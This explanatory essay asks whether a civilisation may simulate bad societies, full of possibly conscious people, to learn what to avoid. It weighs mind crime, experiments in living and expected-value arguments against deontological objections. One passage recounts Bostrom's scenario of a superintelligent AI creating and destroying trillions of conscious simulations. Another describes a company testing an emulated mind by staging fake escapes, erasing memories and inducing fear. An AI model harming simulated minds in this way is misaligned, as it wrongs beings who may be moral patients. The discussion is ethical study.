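# Simulating dystopias and failed ways of life to learn what to avoid

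## What it means to simulate a bad society, and why anyone would

A society that has to choose how to live for a very long time would want to know beforehand which ways of life go badly. One proposal is to simulate them by building a computer model of a bad society, filling it with model people, and running it to see what happens to them. Nobody outside the computer would have to live through the failure, but if the model people are conscious, the designers would be making them live through it.

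A civilisation that has made itself safe from war, plague and its own technology might decide to work out what it values before it does anything irreversible. Philosophers who write about the far future call such a period a long reflection. Suppose this civilisation is considering a way of life in which everyone can watch everyone else at all times and people can remove or rewrite memories. Supporters expect crime to almost disappear and point out that no one would have to live with a traumatic memory. Critics suspect that people will remove the very memories they would need to recognise that something was wrong, so a population could grow steadily more miserable while sincerely reporting that it was content.

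Argument alone will not settle this. A trial with volunteers would take decades and would mostly show how people who already liked the idea fare. Volunteers might also forget that they had wanted to leave. So the civilisation's planners consider simulating a million people who live under total surveillance, with editable memories, for fifty years. If the simulated people are conscious, they would live through a total of fifty million years.

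A run is one execution of the program from given starting conditions. The planners would want several runs, since a society that collapses once may only have been unlucky. They would also have to choose the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the workings of what it models, including individual minds. They are looking for a negative result, a finding that a way of life goes badly. A finding that misery rose for forty years, for example, is worth knowing even if nobody can explain why it rose.

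This report uses three terms for the inhabitants of a simulation. A simulated person is a person-like process inside a simulation, whether or not it is conscious. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake, such as a child but not a thermostat. A victim is a moral patient whom the simulation harms. The million simulated people may not be moral patients. Even if they are, the surveillance society may have no victims if life in it is pleasant.

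The planners' motive is ordinary. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) surveyed the uses of what he calls large-scale social simulations, which model at least tens of thousands of minds, some of the cognitive processing within each, and the interactions between them. He thinks crude ones are already feasible by scaling up strategy games that simulate hundreds of interacting agents. A research group might run many variations of the twenty-first century and count how often nuclear war breaks out. Or it might "peek ahead" at a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that creates it, and then decide not to create it. The surveillance experiment peeks ahead in the same way, but at a social arrangement instead of a technology.

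Saad lists the advantages such data could have over data from elsewhere: it might be cheaper, faster to get, easier to control, or morally preferable. Whether it is morally preferable depends on whether the simulation's inhabitants are conscious. A simulation of nuclear winter can help survivors recover either way, as Saad notes, but a simulation without consciousness contains no suffering. A simulation's usefulness is therefore separate from its moral problems, and someone who looks only at the output may never notice those problems.

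### How the problem came to be stated

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the safety of artificial intelligence, imagined a machine instructed to model the world around it, including people. He compared predicting people with predicting the planets. Early astronomers used cycles and epicycles that bore little resemblance to the solar system. Their successors did far better by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be, accurately enough to deduce Neptune from unexplained perturbations of Uranus. The best predictive model of a human being may also be a detailed working likeness, and at some level of detail that likeness may be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reason that the original would.

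A machine searching for the best model would also test and discard many others. Yudkowsky feared that millions or trillions of these hypotheses would be people "who die when they are disproven". He expected to hear that the end justifies the means, and he did not flatly reject that argument. He wrote that the weight of the future might outweigh this evil, but that the evil would not be light. He wanted a test that could certify some programs as definitely not people, but said he did not have one.

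In Yudkowsky's story, these people are unintended by-products of accurate prediction, and the harm he worries about is that they die. The planners of the surveillance experiment, by contrast, want to create a million model people, and they have chosen conditions that they suspect are bad.

Four years later, the novelist Iain M. Banks named the deliberate version the "Simming Problem" in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). The novel belongs to his series about the Culture, a rich interstellar civilisation in which superintelligent machines called Minds make most of the important decisions. The problem is how true to life a simulation may be. Banks presents it through a history of simulation, which begins with animals wondering what a rival will do next and moves through village councils and war games to computers. Once societies have computers, any prudent one simulates its large decisions before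 making them.

In Banks's telling, most of these questions can be answered without simulating people. Algorithms can predict how a ruling clique or a whole civilisation will react without modelling any of its members, and his societies breed these algorithms and make them compete until the most reliable one wins. But the algorithms sometimes fail, and then the only option is to model the individuals in enough detail that each has a distinct personality. Banks's narrator cannot see how such individuals could react convincingly without also hoping, suffering, caring and dreaming. On this view, faithful copies have rights if the originals did.

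The political scientist Dan Nexon (2012), in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, argued that the more accurate the agents in a simulation are, the harder it is to distinguish them morally from people outside it. On this account, the accuracy that makes a simulation's results worth having also makes the simulation harder to justify morally. Shortcuts such as equations for group behavior would probably work poorly for the surveillance society, because they have to be based on observed groups, and nobody has yet observed a group whose members could rewrite their memories.

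Banks's fictional civilisations give four answers. A small minority simulate whole worlds and delete them as soon as they are done, sometimes for fun, and their neighbours think poorly of them. Others hold that deletion harms no one if it is instant and without warning, since the inhabitants came from nothing and have returned to it. Most civilisations are uneasy with both attitudes, and either never create such populations or create only those they are prepared to keep running indefinitely.

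These answers all concern switching the simulation off. Banks's narrator considers the right to life the most basic right, so the central wrong in the Simming Problem is killing. The answers have different implications for a society that may be bad to live in. A painless deletion spares the inhabitants a frightening end but does nothing about the fifty years before it. Keeping the simulation running forever, the conscientious choice in the novel, would leave them in the surveillance society for life unless the planners changed the conditions once they had their result. Only refusing to create the population guarantees that there are no victims, but the planners would then have to return to the shortcuts.

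Banks also raises, and then doubts, what he calls the Argument of Increasing Decency, which holds that cruelty goes with stupidity, so beings clever enough to build a convincing world will be too decent to mistreat the people in it. His own Minds do not fully support this. Nexon points to one of them, the Caconym, which cites a simulation to show that even the least significant simulated life matters, and later decides to abort that same simulation. In any case, the planners' decency does not protect the simulated people here, because the planners want to run the simulation out of care for their descendants.

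The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term still in use, "mind crime". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014, pages 125–126) lists it among the ways a project to build a superintelligent machine could go wrong. Such a machine might create trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology and sociology. It might expose them to various stimuli in simulated environments, study their reactions, and destroy them once they provided no more information, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. The victims could outnumber those of any genocide in history by orders of magnitude.

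Bostrom gave mind crime its own name partly because it is easy to overlook. People do not normally think that events inside a computer matter morally, except through their effects outside it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that the other disasters in the chapter end humanity and so can happen only once, whereas mind crime lets the humans outside carry on and "could easily happen twice". The planners could run a dozen simulations without noticing anything wrong in their own world.

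Bostrom wrote that whether it is wrong to create conscious simulations would depend a great deal on the conditions in which they live, and in particular on how good or bad their experience feels. This leaves room for a lot of harmless social simulation, but much less for deliberately simulating a dystopia, where the bad conditions are what is being studied. The surveillance society lies somewhere between the two, because the planners do not know whether it would be harmless or dystopian. If they were certain it would go badly, they would have little reason to simulate it except to find out why.

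The term is no longer limited to minds inside a superintelligence. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) applies it to the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*. In this wider sense, mind crime means moral wrongs done to minds that exist inside a computation, whether a machine or a committee of humans started the program.

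### Three questions and four positions

Discussion of such cases tends to run together three questions:

1. May the planners run the simulation?
2. If the results of such a simulation already exist, may they use them?
3. Could they learn the same thing without victims?

Suppose the planners refuse to simulate the surveillance society, then find in an archive the complete record of a simulation that a less scrupulous government ran two centuries earlier. Whatever its million inhabitants went through is over. The planners can consistently believe that running it was an atrocity and that they ought to read the record. Some people defend a similar position on the data from the Nazi experiments at Dachau. The planners can also consistently believe that the record should stay unread. Their refusal to run the simulation themselves doesn't commit them to either view.

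The question about learning without victims concerns substitutes, which are methods meant to yield the same negative result without creating victims. A good substitute would make the run very hard to defend, even for someone who thinks knowledge can be worth suffering, because the suffering would add no knowledge. But the lack of a substitute does not make the run permissible, since a decent civilisation may have to go without knowing some things. Even if the planners found a substitute, they would still have to decide what to do with the archive.

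People who think about the planners' choice mostly end up in one of four positions:

- The knowledge can justify the suffering, because a million bad lives are a smaller evil than a civilisation's whole future spent on the same mistake.
- The knowledge cannot justify the suffering, because to make people suffer for the instruction of others is to wrong them, however many others benefit.
- No one suffers in a computer, so the planners have nothing to justify.
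- The planners should learn only by methods without victims, and accept whatever ignorance remains.

The last of these is more a policy than a rival to the others, and people can adopt it for different reasons. Some may think the suffering would be unjustifiable, while others may have no settled opinion about consciousness and not want to risk causing suffering.

Unlike the claims around it, the claim that no one suffers in a computer is factual rather than moral. Saad doubts that it will stay true. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, he puts the chance that people will run them on a large scale intentionally at about 60 per cent, that people will do so unwittingly at about 40 per cent, and that no one will do so at about 25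 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some people could run them intentionally and others unwittingly. Together, his estimates imply a roughly 45 per cent chance that conscious simulations will run in large numbers, and a roughly 24 per cent chance that some people will run them on that scale while believing they are not conscious. These are one philosopher's personal estimates and are not derived from a model. But even a much lower figure would matter to planners who are about to create a million simulated people, since they could be among those who are mistaken.

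Another commenter in *Superintelligence 12* took the view that the knowledge can justify the suffering. He considered a machine that runs conscious simulations only until it matures enough to see that its own values forbid them, and he counted this as a qualified success. He wrote that the harm would be large in absolute terms, but that the benefits would outweigh it by a huge factor. He was much less confident about a machine that kept running such simulations throughout its existence.

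Part of his reasoning was that time spent preventing the simulations might allow a hostile machine to arrive first, and that even a slight increase in that risk could be unacceptable. Planners in a long reflection cannot use this argument, because they are safe from catastrophe by definition, no rival is about to overtake them, and they can wait a century for a better method. They have to justify simulating the surveillance society by the value of the result.

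## The case for: what a simulated failure could teach

Supporters of such simulations start from the idea that people can test a way of life by living it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that while people remain imperfect, they need "different experiments of living" for the same reason that they need different opinions. He thought the worth of different ways of life should be "proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them". If he was right, planners can't judge a surveillance society until somebody has lived in it.

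### A life as evidence

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) takes up the puzzle of how living by a theory could show that the theory is false. Her main example is Mill himself, whose upbringing she treats as an experiment that his father carried out on him. James Mill raised his son on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount.

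Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that he first read Bentham at fifteen and decided to become a reformer of the world. For several years this made him happy. Then, in the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant, and he realised that he would not. "I seemed to have nothing left to live for," he wrote.

Mill thought his teachers had used praise, blame, reward and punishment to make him associate pleasure with the general good. But they had also drilled him in analysis, which he believed had dissolved that association because it rested only on habit. He still believed that sympathy with other people was the surest source of happiness, but knowing this did not make him feel it. After less than half a year, a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears, and he began to recover. Wordsworth's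 poems, which he read in 1828, persuaded him that there was lasting happiness in quiet contemplation.

*On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes the test that Anderson draws from this. A conception of the good has to give a person a compelling understanding of herself that explains and resolves her predicament, including why she fell into crisis and why she recovered. Bentham's theory failed this test because Mill had lived as it recommended, his life had become miserable, and the theory offered him no remedy. Anderson calls this disconfirmation, the word scientists use when an observation counts against a hypothesis.

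A single failure doesn't settle what went wrong, though. Mill never gave up the view that happiness is the end of life. He changed his mind about how to reach it, concluding that people become happy only by aiming at something else, and he came to think that feelings need as much cultivation as the intellect. Someone more loyal to Bentham could keep the theory and blame the drilling, the lack of a friend to confide in, or the "dull state of nerves" that Mill himself mentions. Nobody raised another child like Mill on the same principles but without the early training in analysis, so there was no comparison to show whether that training was to blame.

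The failure was also easy to miss from outside. Mill kept working mechanically all winter, and even wrote and delivered speeches at his debating society, so he would have looked productive. The planners would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the inhabitants' memories could be edited, neither their output nor their testimony would be reliable, so the planners would have to measure how they feel from day to day.

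*On Liberty* only partly supports the planners' case. Mill wanted free scope for different characters only "short of injury to others", and he wanted people to try a way of life when they thought fit. Mill's own childhood was an experiment chosen by his father, and the simulated people would be in the same position as that child. Mill and Anderson therefore help to show that a life can be evidence, but their arguments don't justify creating such lives.

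They also write mainly about individuals. Schliesser describes how the philosopher Ryan Muldoon extended the idea to groups in 2015. In Muldoon's version, the members of a group discover new ways of living together over time and learn why some of their existing arrangements work. Schliesser's example is New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and educated his workers, postponed child labour so that children could go to school, and made a lot of money. He claimed that two decades of "multiplied experiments" had proved his principles, and that these principles applied to all times, persons and circumstances.

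Schliesser points out that Owen published neither his protocols nor his data. The village children also learned Owen's principles from an early age, so their approval would have proved little. There was only one New Lanark, but with an accurate simulation, Owen could have run the village a hundred times, with and without the schooling.

### Why distant societies are hard to judge

New Lanark was at least a village of wage earners in a market economy, a kind of place Owen knew well, but nobody has experience of anything like the surveillance society. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people can judge societies close to their own much better than distant ones. He was criticising philosophers who are guided by an ideal of the perfectly just society, but his reasons also support simulation.

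Gaus (2018) imagines a society with four matters to organise: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. At present a bureaucracy handles public goods and the market handles the rest. A market socialist wants to keep the market for private goods and put everything else to a vote. Suppose the present society scores 50 for justice and the socialist's ideal scores 100. Letting people vote on public goods would be a step towards the ideal, but it might lower the score to 40, because incomes would still be unequal and the rich could dominate the vote. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but would move the society away from the ideal. Reformers can either take the nearby improvement or give it up to pursue the ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls The Choice.

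The Choice would be less troubling if anyone could be sure about the 100. Gaus asks what life would be like if the market supplied public goods, a bureaucracy distributed private goods, voters set incomes and the market allocated jobs. Hardly anyone could answer, because social scientists have mostly studied societies in which markets supply private goods and set most incomes.

He uses a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman to explain the problem. In the model, a system has N parts and each part interacts with K others. If K is zero, every part contributes to the total independently. In the four-part society, twelve facts (three options for each of four matters) would then determine the scores of all 81 societies, and reformers could learn those facts from societies similar to their own. If K is three, each part's contribution depends on all the others. Reformers could not then predict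 one society's score from its neighbour's, and would have to find all 81 scores separately. With ten matters, they would need 30 facts if the parts were independent and 59,049 if each part depended on all the others. Real societies presumably lie somewhere in between, but Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up real institutions depend strongly on one another.

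The planners' proposal has two parts that could interact in this way. A town could try total surveillance without memory editing, and a clinic could try memory editing without surveillance. Both trials could go well, but neither would show how the combination affects people. In the combined society, someone who erased the memory of a humiliation would live among neighbours who had watched it happen and still remembered it.

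Supporters conclude that someone has to observe the combination itself, and that simulation is the least reckless way to observe it. Simulation would also help with The Choice. If repeated runs gave the socialist's ideal a score of 30, reformers could settle for the nearby arrangement that scores 60 without regret. A run might also reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. According to *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), Gaus holds that people in homogeneous societies can picture very few alternatives to their own. A civilisation that has spent centuries in safe and orderly reflection may well be homogeneous.

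But Gaus's argument also makes it harder to trust the simulation. Its builders have to decide how the simulated people react, and if they take their rules from studies of familiar societies, the output will be no more reliable than the planners' own guesses. Supporters can answer that they would simulate individual minds and let the social effects emerge, since human psychology varies less between societies than the effects of institutions do. That seems reasonable for voting and markets, but less convincing for memory editing, which changes the minds themselves. Nobody could directly check the external validity of the surveillance simulation, meaning how far its results hold in the outside world, without building a surveillance society.

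### What the planners could look for

Saad suggests that, besides counting nuclear wars, a research group could study how catastrophes set each other off, for instance how often a climate disaster leads to a world war or a pandemic. Some existing simulations of catastrophe contain no minds. Saad cites a 2022 study in which Xia and colleagues modelled the effect of nuclear war on the world's food supply and estimated that a large war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. He notes that a concrete figure like this can move the public and policymakers more than a general argument about the danger.

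The case for simulation is stronger when a mistake would be final. Trial and error works only if someone survives the error and learns from it. If a technology destroys any civilisation that builds it, Saad's idea of peeking ahead may be the only way to get experience of it. Some social arrangements might be nearly as hard to undo. For example, a population that had erased its memories of any other way of life would be unlikely to want to go back.

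Saad is particularly hopeful about studying how values change over generations. Nobody can experiment on the values of a whole population, and the historical evidence is noisy and sparse. In a simulation, researchers could start with different mixes of values, such as attachment to tradition and openness to change, and see which mixes last and when one set of values becomes permanent. Saad thinks a value that does a little good for a very long time could be much better than one that does enormous good but soon disappears. The planners might find that the first generation under surveillance keeps its old ideas about privacy and copes well, while its grandchildren do not. Fifty years would barely be long enough to see this, and every extra decade would add ten million person-years to each run.

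Saad's last use of this kind fits the long reflection. Before a civilisation permanently chooses its long-term future, it could simulate the options as a safety check, to find advantages and drawbacks it had overlooked. It could also adjust a design and try again, so a bad result would not have to rule out the surveillance society. The planners might find that it works well if people are allowed to edit only their memories of violence.

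These arguments rest on the idea that ignorance harms people too. Saad imagines a psychological treatment that would reduce future suffering by one per cent and that only a simulation would reveal. If trillions of people will live, he argues, failing to find the treatment would be a catastrophe, even though the harm would be spread so thinly that no one would notice it. Supporters can say the same about failing to discover that a way of life is bad when a simulation would have exposed it. The people who would live that way are as real as anyone in the simulation, and there are likely to be far more of them.

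Saad thinks planners with superintelligent advisers might not need simulations, but he does not think anyone should count on this. Predicting a society from fundamental physics would take too much computation even for a superintelligent machine, so the machine would also need approximations, and a simulation is one way of making them.

A totalitarian regime could also use a study of how values become permanent to make its own values permanent. If the planners learn why a dystopia collapses, someone else could use their findings to keep one going. Saad gives a real example of a similar reversal. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to look for new drugs, normally penalised its model for proposing toxic molecules. For a conference, its researchers rewarded toxicity instead. Within six hours, the model had identified 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be more toxic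 than a threshold set by one of the deadliest chemical weapons. The researchers had worked in the field for decades without thinking about this kind of misuse.

### What a failed run proves

Suppose the planners run the surveillance society once and it goes badly. They have learned that it can go badly, at least in the simulation and from those starting conditions. If its supporters claimed that it could not fail, they were wrong. But the planners do not know how likely failure is, because a single failure is consistent with a society that always fails and with one that fails once in fifty runs.

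To estimate how likely a simulated society is to fail, researchers have to repeat the run. If three runs out of ten fail, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. Thirty failures in a hundred would narrow it to about 21 to 40 per cent. Ten runs without a failure would not rule out a high failure rate, because a society that fails a quarter of the time would still produce that result in about one of every eighteen sets of ten runs.

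These figures describe the simulation, and more runs make them more precise without making the simulation more accurate. If the builders have misunderstood how people feel after losing a memory, every run will repeat the mistake. Thirty failures in a hundred runs also mean little if the planners began half the runs with a famine. Saad warns that wrong conclusions from such research could lead people to take misguided precautions. A large number of runs might make a wrong conclusion look reliable.

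If misery rises for forty years, the planners would also want to know whether the cause was the surveillance, the memory editing, the combination, or some accident of the starting conditions. Unlike historians, they can return to the same starting point and change one thing. They could run one version with both features, one with each feature alone, and one with neither. If misery rises only in the version with both, they have found an interaction of the kind Gaus worries about. Each version needs several runs, because in a complicated simulation a tiny, irrelevant change can send events in a different direction.

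The cause of a failure is easier to find in a simpler simulation. Saad recounts that in 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling gave simple model agents a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind, and found that they ended up segregated even when they started out mixed. The agents had so few rules that there were few other possible causes, whereas a simulation of a million detailed minds would have a great many.

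If the planners do not know why a simulated society failed, they have evidence against that exact society but much less help in judging the next proposal. When someone then suggests letting people edit only traumatic memories, the planners cannot tell whether the old result applies, and they may have to simulate the new version too. An explanation would let them rule out many variants at once. It would also give them something to check outside the simulation. If they found that people become anxious when others remember things they have forgotten, they could look for the same anxiety in real people with memory loss.

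The planners also need to decide what counts as failure before they run the simulation. A record of fifty years in a million lives will contain some bad trend, and a critic who looks for one afterwards will find it. If any bad trend counts as failure, the planners will condemn good societies along with bad ones, which can be very harmful.

### Whether the knowledge is worth its price

A simple calculation shows how costly. Suppose the planners will adopt the surveillance society unless the simulation warns them against it, and will abandon it if they get a warning. Let *b* be the chance that the way of life is bad, *H* the harm if they adopt it and it is bad, and *G* the good they lose if they abandon it and it was sound. Let *s* be the chance that the simulation flags a bad way of life, and *f* the chance that it flags a sound one. The expected gain from following the warnings is then:

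Gain = *b* × *s* × *H* − (1 − *b*) × *f* × *G*

The first part is the harm that correct warnings prevent, and the second is the good that false alarms throw away.

Suppose *b* is 0.1, *s* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.02. Let *H* be 10 billion person-years of severe suffering, equivalent to ten billion people suffering severely for one year, and let *G* be 20 billion person-years of good life. On average, correct warnings prevent 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7 billion person-years of suffering, while false alarms prevent 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.36 billion person-years of good life. The net gain is 0.34 billion person-years.

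The planners then have to subtract the suffering inside the simulation. Ten runs of a million people for fifty years contain 500 million person-years. If the inhabitants spend 30 per cent of that time in severe suffering, subtracting those 0.15 billion person-years leaves a net gain of 0.19 billion. A hundred runs would contain 1.5 billion person-years of severe suffering, more than four times the gain before subtraction. Better accuracy could not make up for that, since even a perfect simulation, with *s* at 1 and *f* at 0, would gain only 1 billion.

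The result depends heavily on *f*:

| Chance of flagging a sound way of life (*f*) | Gain from following warnings (billion person-years) | Gain after the cost of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| 0.10 | −1.10 | −1.25 |

With *f* at 0.1, the planners would do better to ignore the simulation than to follow it, even though it would still catch 70 per cent of bad societies and clear 90 per cent of sound ones. Sound societies are nine times as common as bad ones in this example, so 56 per cent of the warnings would be false, and each false alarm does twice as much harm as a correct warning prevents. The planners would have no reason to run the simulation if they knew this beforehand, and its victims would have suffered for nothing if the planners found out only afterwards.

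Supporters can object that the example is too harsh. The planners are in no hurry, so they could respond to a warning by investigating further instead of giving up. A false alarm would then only delay them. If that lowers *G* to 2 billion, the gain is 0.52 billion even with *f* at 0.1. The same applies if the next best way of life is nearly as good as the one they abandon.

The estimate of the harm done by the runs, 0.15 billion, may also be too high, because it assumes that every run goes badly. The planners think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the society is bad. If severe suffering occurs only in a bad society, the expected harm falls to 0.015 billion for ten runs and 0.15 billion for a hundred. The planners could also stop after the first few disasters, although they would then have to decide what to do with the million people in each one.

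A supporter who cares about the very long term will say that these stakes are far too low. If the way of life lasts a thousand times as long, *H* and *G* both become a thousand times larger, and the gain rises from 0.34 billion to 340 billion. The suffering in ten runs stays the same. This is probably the strongest argument for simulating bad societies, since almost any amount of suffering in a simulation is small next to a future of that size. But larger stakes do not make the warnings more accurate. With *f* at 0.1 and *G* as large as *H* requires in the original example, following them would lose 1,100 billion person-years instead of 1.1 billion.

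So the planners need to know *s* and *f*, and neither is easy to find out. They could simulate societies whose history they already know and see which ones the simulation flags. Testing *f* might do little harm, because the simulated societies would be ones in which people lived reasonably well. Fifty such tests would produce about one false alarm if *f* is 0.02 and about five if it is 0.1. But to test *s*, they would have to simulate societies that went badly, and those would contain victims. Gaus's problem applies here too, because a simulation that does well on familiar societies may do badly on one that nobody has seen.

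The calculation also rests on moral assumptions. It treats a year of severe suffering as exactly as bad as a year of good life is good. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should multiply both *H* and the harm done by the runs by ten, which makes the warnings worth following even with *f* at 0.1. The calculation also counts a year of a simulated person's suffering as much as a year of anyone else's. Planners who think there is only a one in ten chance that the simulated people are conscious might divide the harm done by the runs by ten, but if those people did turn out to be conscious, they would suffer no less.

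Finally, the calculation adds up person-years across different people, as though it did not matter who suffers and who benefits. Critics of the simulation reject that step, so for them no value of *H* could be large enough to justify it. Even someone who accepts the step has to compare the simulation with less harmful ways of learning the same thing. If studying history would identify half of the bad societies without harming anyone, the benefit of the simulation includes only the additional ones it identifies.

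## The case against: people made to suffer for others' knowledge

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers asks when anyone may create a simulation. He considers an intelligence agency that creates simulated people with working simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. He thinks this would perhaps be acceptable if the simulated people are not conscious, but horrific if they are conscious and suffer.

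The agency knows it will cause pain, while the planners of the surveillance society only suspect they might. But both want to watch people in conditions that nobody is allowed to impose on people outside a simulation. We assume for now that the simulated people are conscious and so can be wronged.

Chalmers thinks a fully simulated human would then matter as much as an ordinary one, so it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. In reply to the objection that it is unreasonable to sacrifice a human being for a few computer processes, he asks whether, if our own world is a simulation, the people running it may kill five of us to save one of themselves. He thinks not, and adds that having the power to do it would not make it right. He makes the same argument against the view that simulated people count for less because their world is inside another one, or because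 their lives are short.

His reversal is about killing, but it extends easily to the planners' experiment. Suppose the twentieth century was a simulation run, and someone in another universe learned from its famines how to avoid famine. It is hard to imagine a survivor hearing this and agreeing that nobody had wronged her.

Still, the reversal mainly supports the claim that simulated people count equally. If all six people count equally, killing five to save one does more harm than good, so even someone who cares only about the number of lives saved would reject it. The planners, however, would be harming up to a million people to protect billions. They could agree with Chalmers about everything and still think the benefit outweighs the harm, so their critics have to explain why the simulations would be wrong even if it does.

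### Used as a means

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to someone else's purposes. A passenger may still use a bus driver to get to work, because the driver has agreed to drive and has his own reasons for doing so. The people in the surveillance simulation did not agree to take part. The planners could not ask them before they existed, and telling them later would probably spoil the experiment.

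John Rawls and Robert Nozick made a related objection in the 1970s, usually known as the separateness of persons. It can be sensible to put up with pain at the dentist today to have healthy teeth next year, because the same person gets both the pain and the teeth. Rawls complained that utilitarians reason about a whole society this way, as if it were one person. Nozick added that no larger being exists to enjoy the overall benefit. If the planners make one person miserable to help another, the second person's gain does not compensate the first.

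Most public policies that burden people also benefit them in some way. Someone who pays taxes for a road can at least drive on it. The simulated people would get nothing from the planners' discovery, because it would be used only outside the simulation.

Deontological moral theories judge choices by something other than their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates their disagreement with theories that judge by results alone, using a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The most familiar kind of deontologist says that she must not, however good the result, even if killing him would prevent other people from committing five similar murders.

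Someone who judges acts by their results can try to reach the same verdict by arguing that nobody would trust hospitals whose surgeons did this. But as Chalmers notes, this argument doesn't count against a rule that permits killing only when it saves more lives and nobody will ever find out. Such a rule might have better consequences, yet it still seems immoral. The secrecy it requires would be unusually easy to maintain in a private simulation.

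Some deontologists think it matters whether an agent intends a harm or only foresees it. On this view, Yudkowsky's machine, which creates people as a by-product of making predictions, might do something less bad than the intelligence agency, which needs its subjects to be in pain. The planners are harder to classify. They want to know whether the surveillance society makes people miserable, and they would be glad if it did not. But to check that their simulation can detect a bad society, they would have to run one they already knew was bad, and they would then be intending the misery.

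Many deontologists also distinguish between redirecting a threat and creating one. They think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but may not start a trolley rolling towards that one person to save the five. The planners would be creating a threat, because nothing threatens the simulated people until somebody creates them.

### What a project could do to one person

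In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080 that uses brain scans of thousands of volunteers to build an emulation of a human brain, named Emma. Before selling her labour, the company wants to make sure that her goals are compatible with human interests.

The company's engineers put Emma in virtual worlds and let her think she has escaped. If she then makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. They induce fear when she has unwanted thoughts. They also put her through bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion to see whether her values survive. This takes about ten million years of her subjective time, and they then test copies of her for another ten billion.

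Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political say. The surveillance experiment would involve several of the same wrongs. For example, its inhabitants would not know their world was a simulation, could not leave it, and would be watched by the planners as well as by each other.

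There could be other harms nobody has thought of. Bradley and Saad point out that an unfamiliar kind of mind may be able to suffer in ways that humans cannot undergo or even imagine. Perhaps someone who has erased the memory of a bereavement still feels a sort of grief, with no idea what it is about. Planners who did not know this was possible would not know how to measure it.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating AI systems like Emma and aligning them, which means making their goals match human values. They think developers should delay until they have dealt with the ethical problems, though they do not claim that aligning such systems ethically is impossible. They would support a delay even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. Over billions of years of experience, a 1 per cent chance of wronging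 someone is a lot of expected harm. Bradley and Saad point out that people already find much smaller risks unacceptable when airlines impose them on passengers.

Bradley and Saad write about Emma's training, but their reasoning applies to simulated societies too. If anything, the planners have less of an excuse, because the million simulated people are no danger to anyone. The company can argue that an untested Emma would be dangerous, although Bradley and Saad reply that it created the danger itself.

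### When the whole future is at stake

The best reply to these arguments is that few people think a moral constraint should hold whatever the consequences. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a threshold constraint, which prohibits a kind of act only up to a certain point. Someone who accepts such a constraint might refuse to torture one person to save five but agree to do it to save a city.

On the figures used earlier, ten runs contain 0.15 billion person-years of severe suffering, and acting on correct warnings prevents 0.7 billion. That ratio, a little under five to one, is close to the one in Transplant, so anyone who thinks the surgeon must not kill should probably object to the runs too. But a longer future increases only the amount of suffering prevented. If the chosen way of life lasts a million times longer, the ratio is about 4.7 million to one. With a long enough future, the ratio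 will exceed any finite threshold for justifying the runs.

This should worry the planners too, because nearly every decision in a long reflection affects the whole future, so a threshold of this kind would leave them with hardly any constraints. They would be allowed to torture a million people outside the simulation if doing so made a good future slightly more likely. The forum post *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes Olle Häggström's summary of Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe can matter more than saving a million lives. People who accept this and think that only the numbers matter will struggle to explain why the same reduction could not justify harming a million people.

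Perhaps this shows that something is wrong with thresholds. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Larry Alexander's complaint that they are ad hoc and arbitrary. Alexander says deontologists add them to escape devastating counterexamples, and nothing in the rest of their theory supports them. A deontologist who agreed could go back to saying that the simulation is wrong however much harm it would prevent, but would then also have to say that torturing one person to save a city is wrong.

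In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects what he calls the Stakes Principle, the view that moral constraints tend to become insignificant once enough value is at stake. His main example comes from T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has trapped a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. The staff can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think they should rescue him no matter how many viewers this would annoy. If they are right, an enormous amount of value does not automatically settle what to do.

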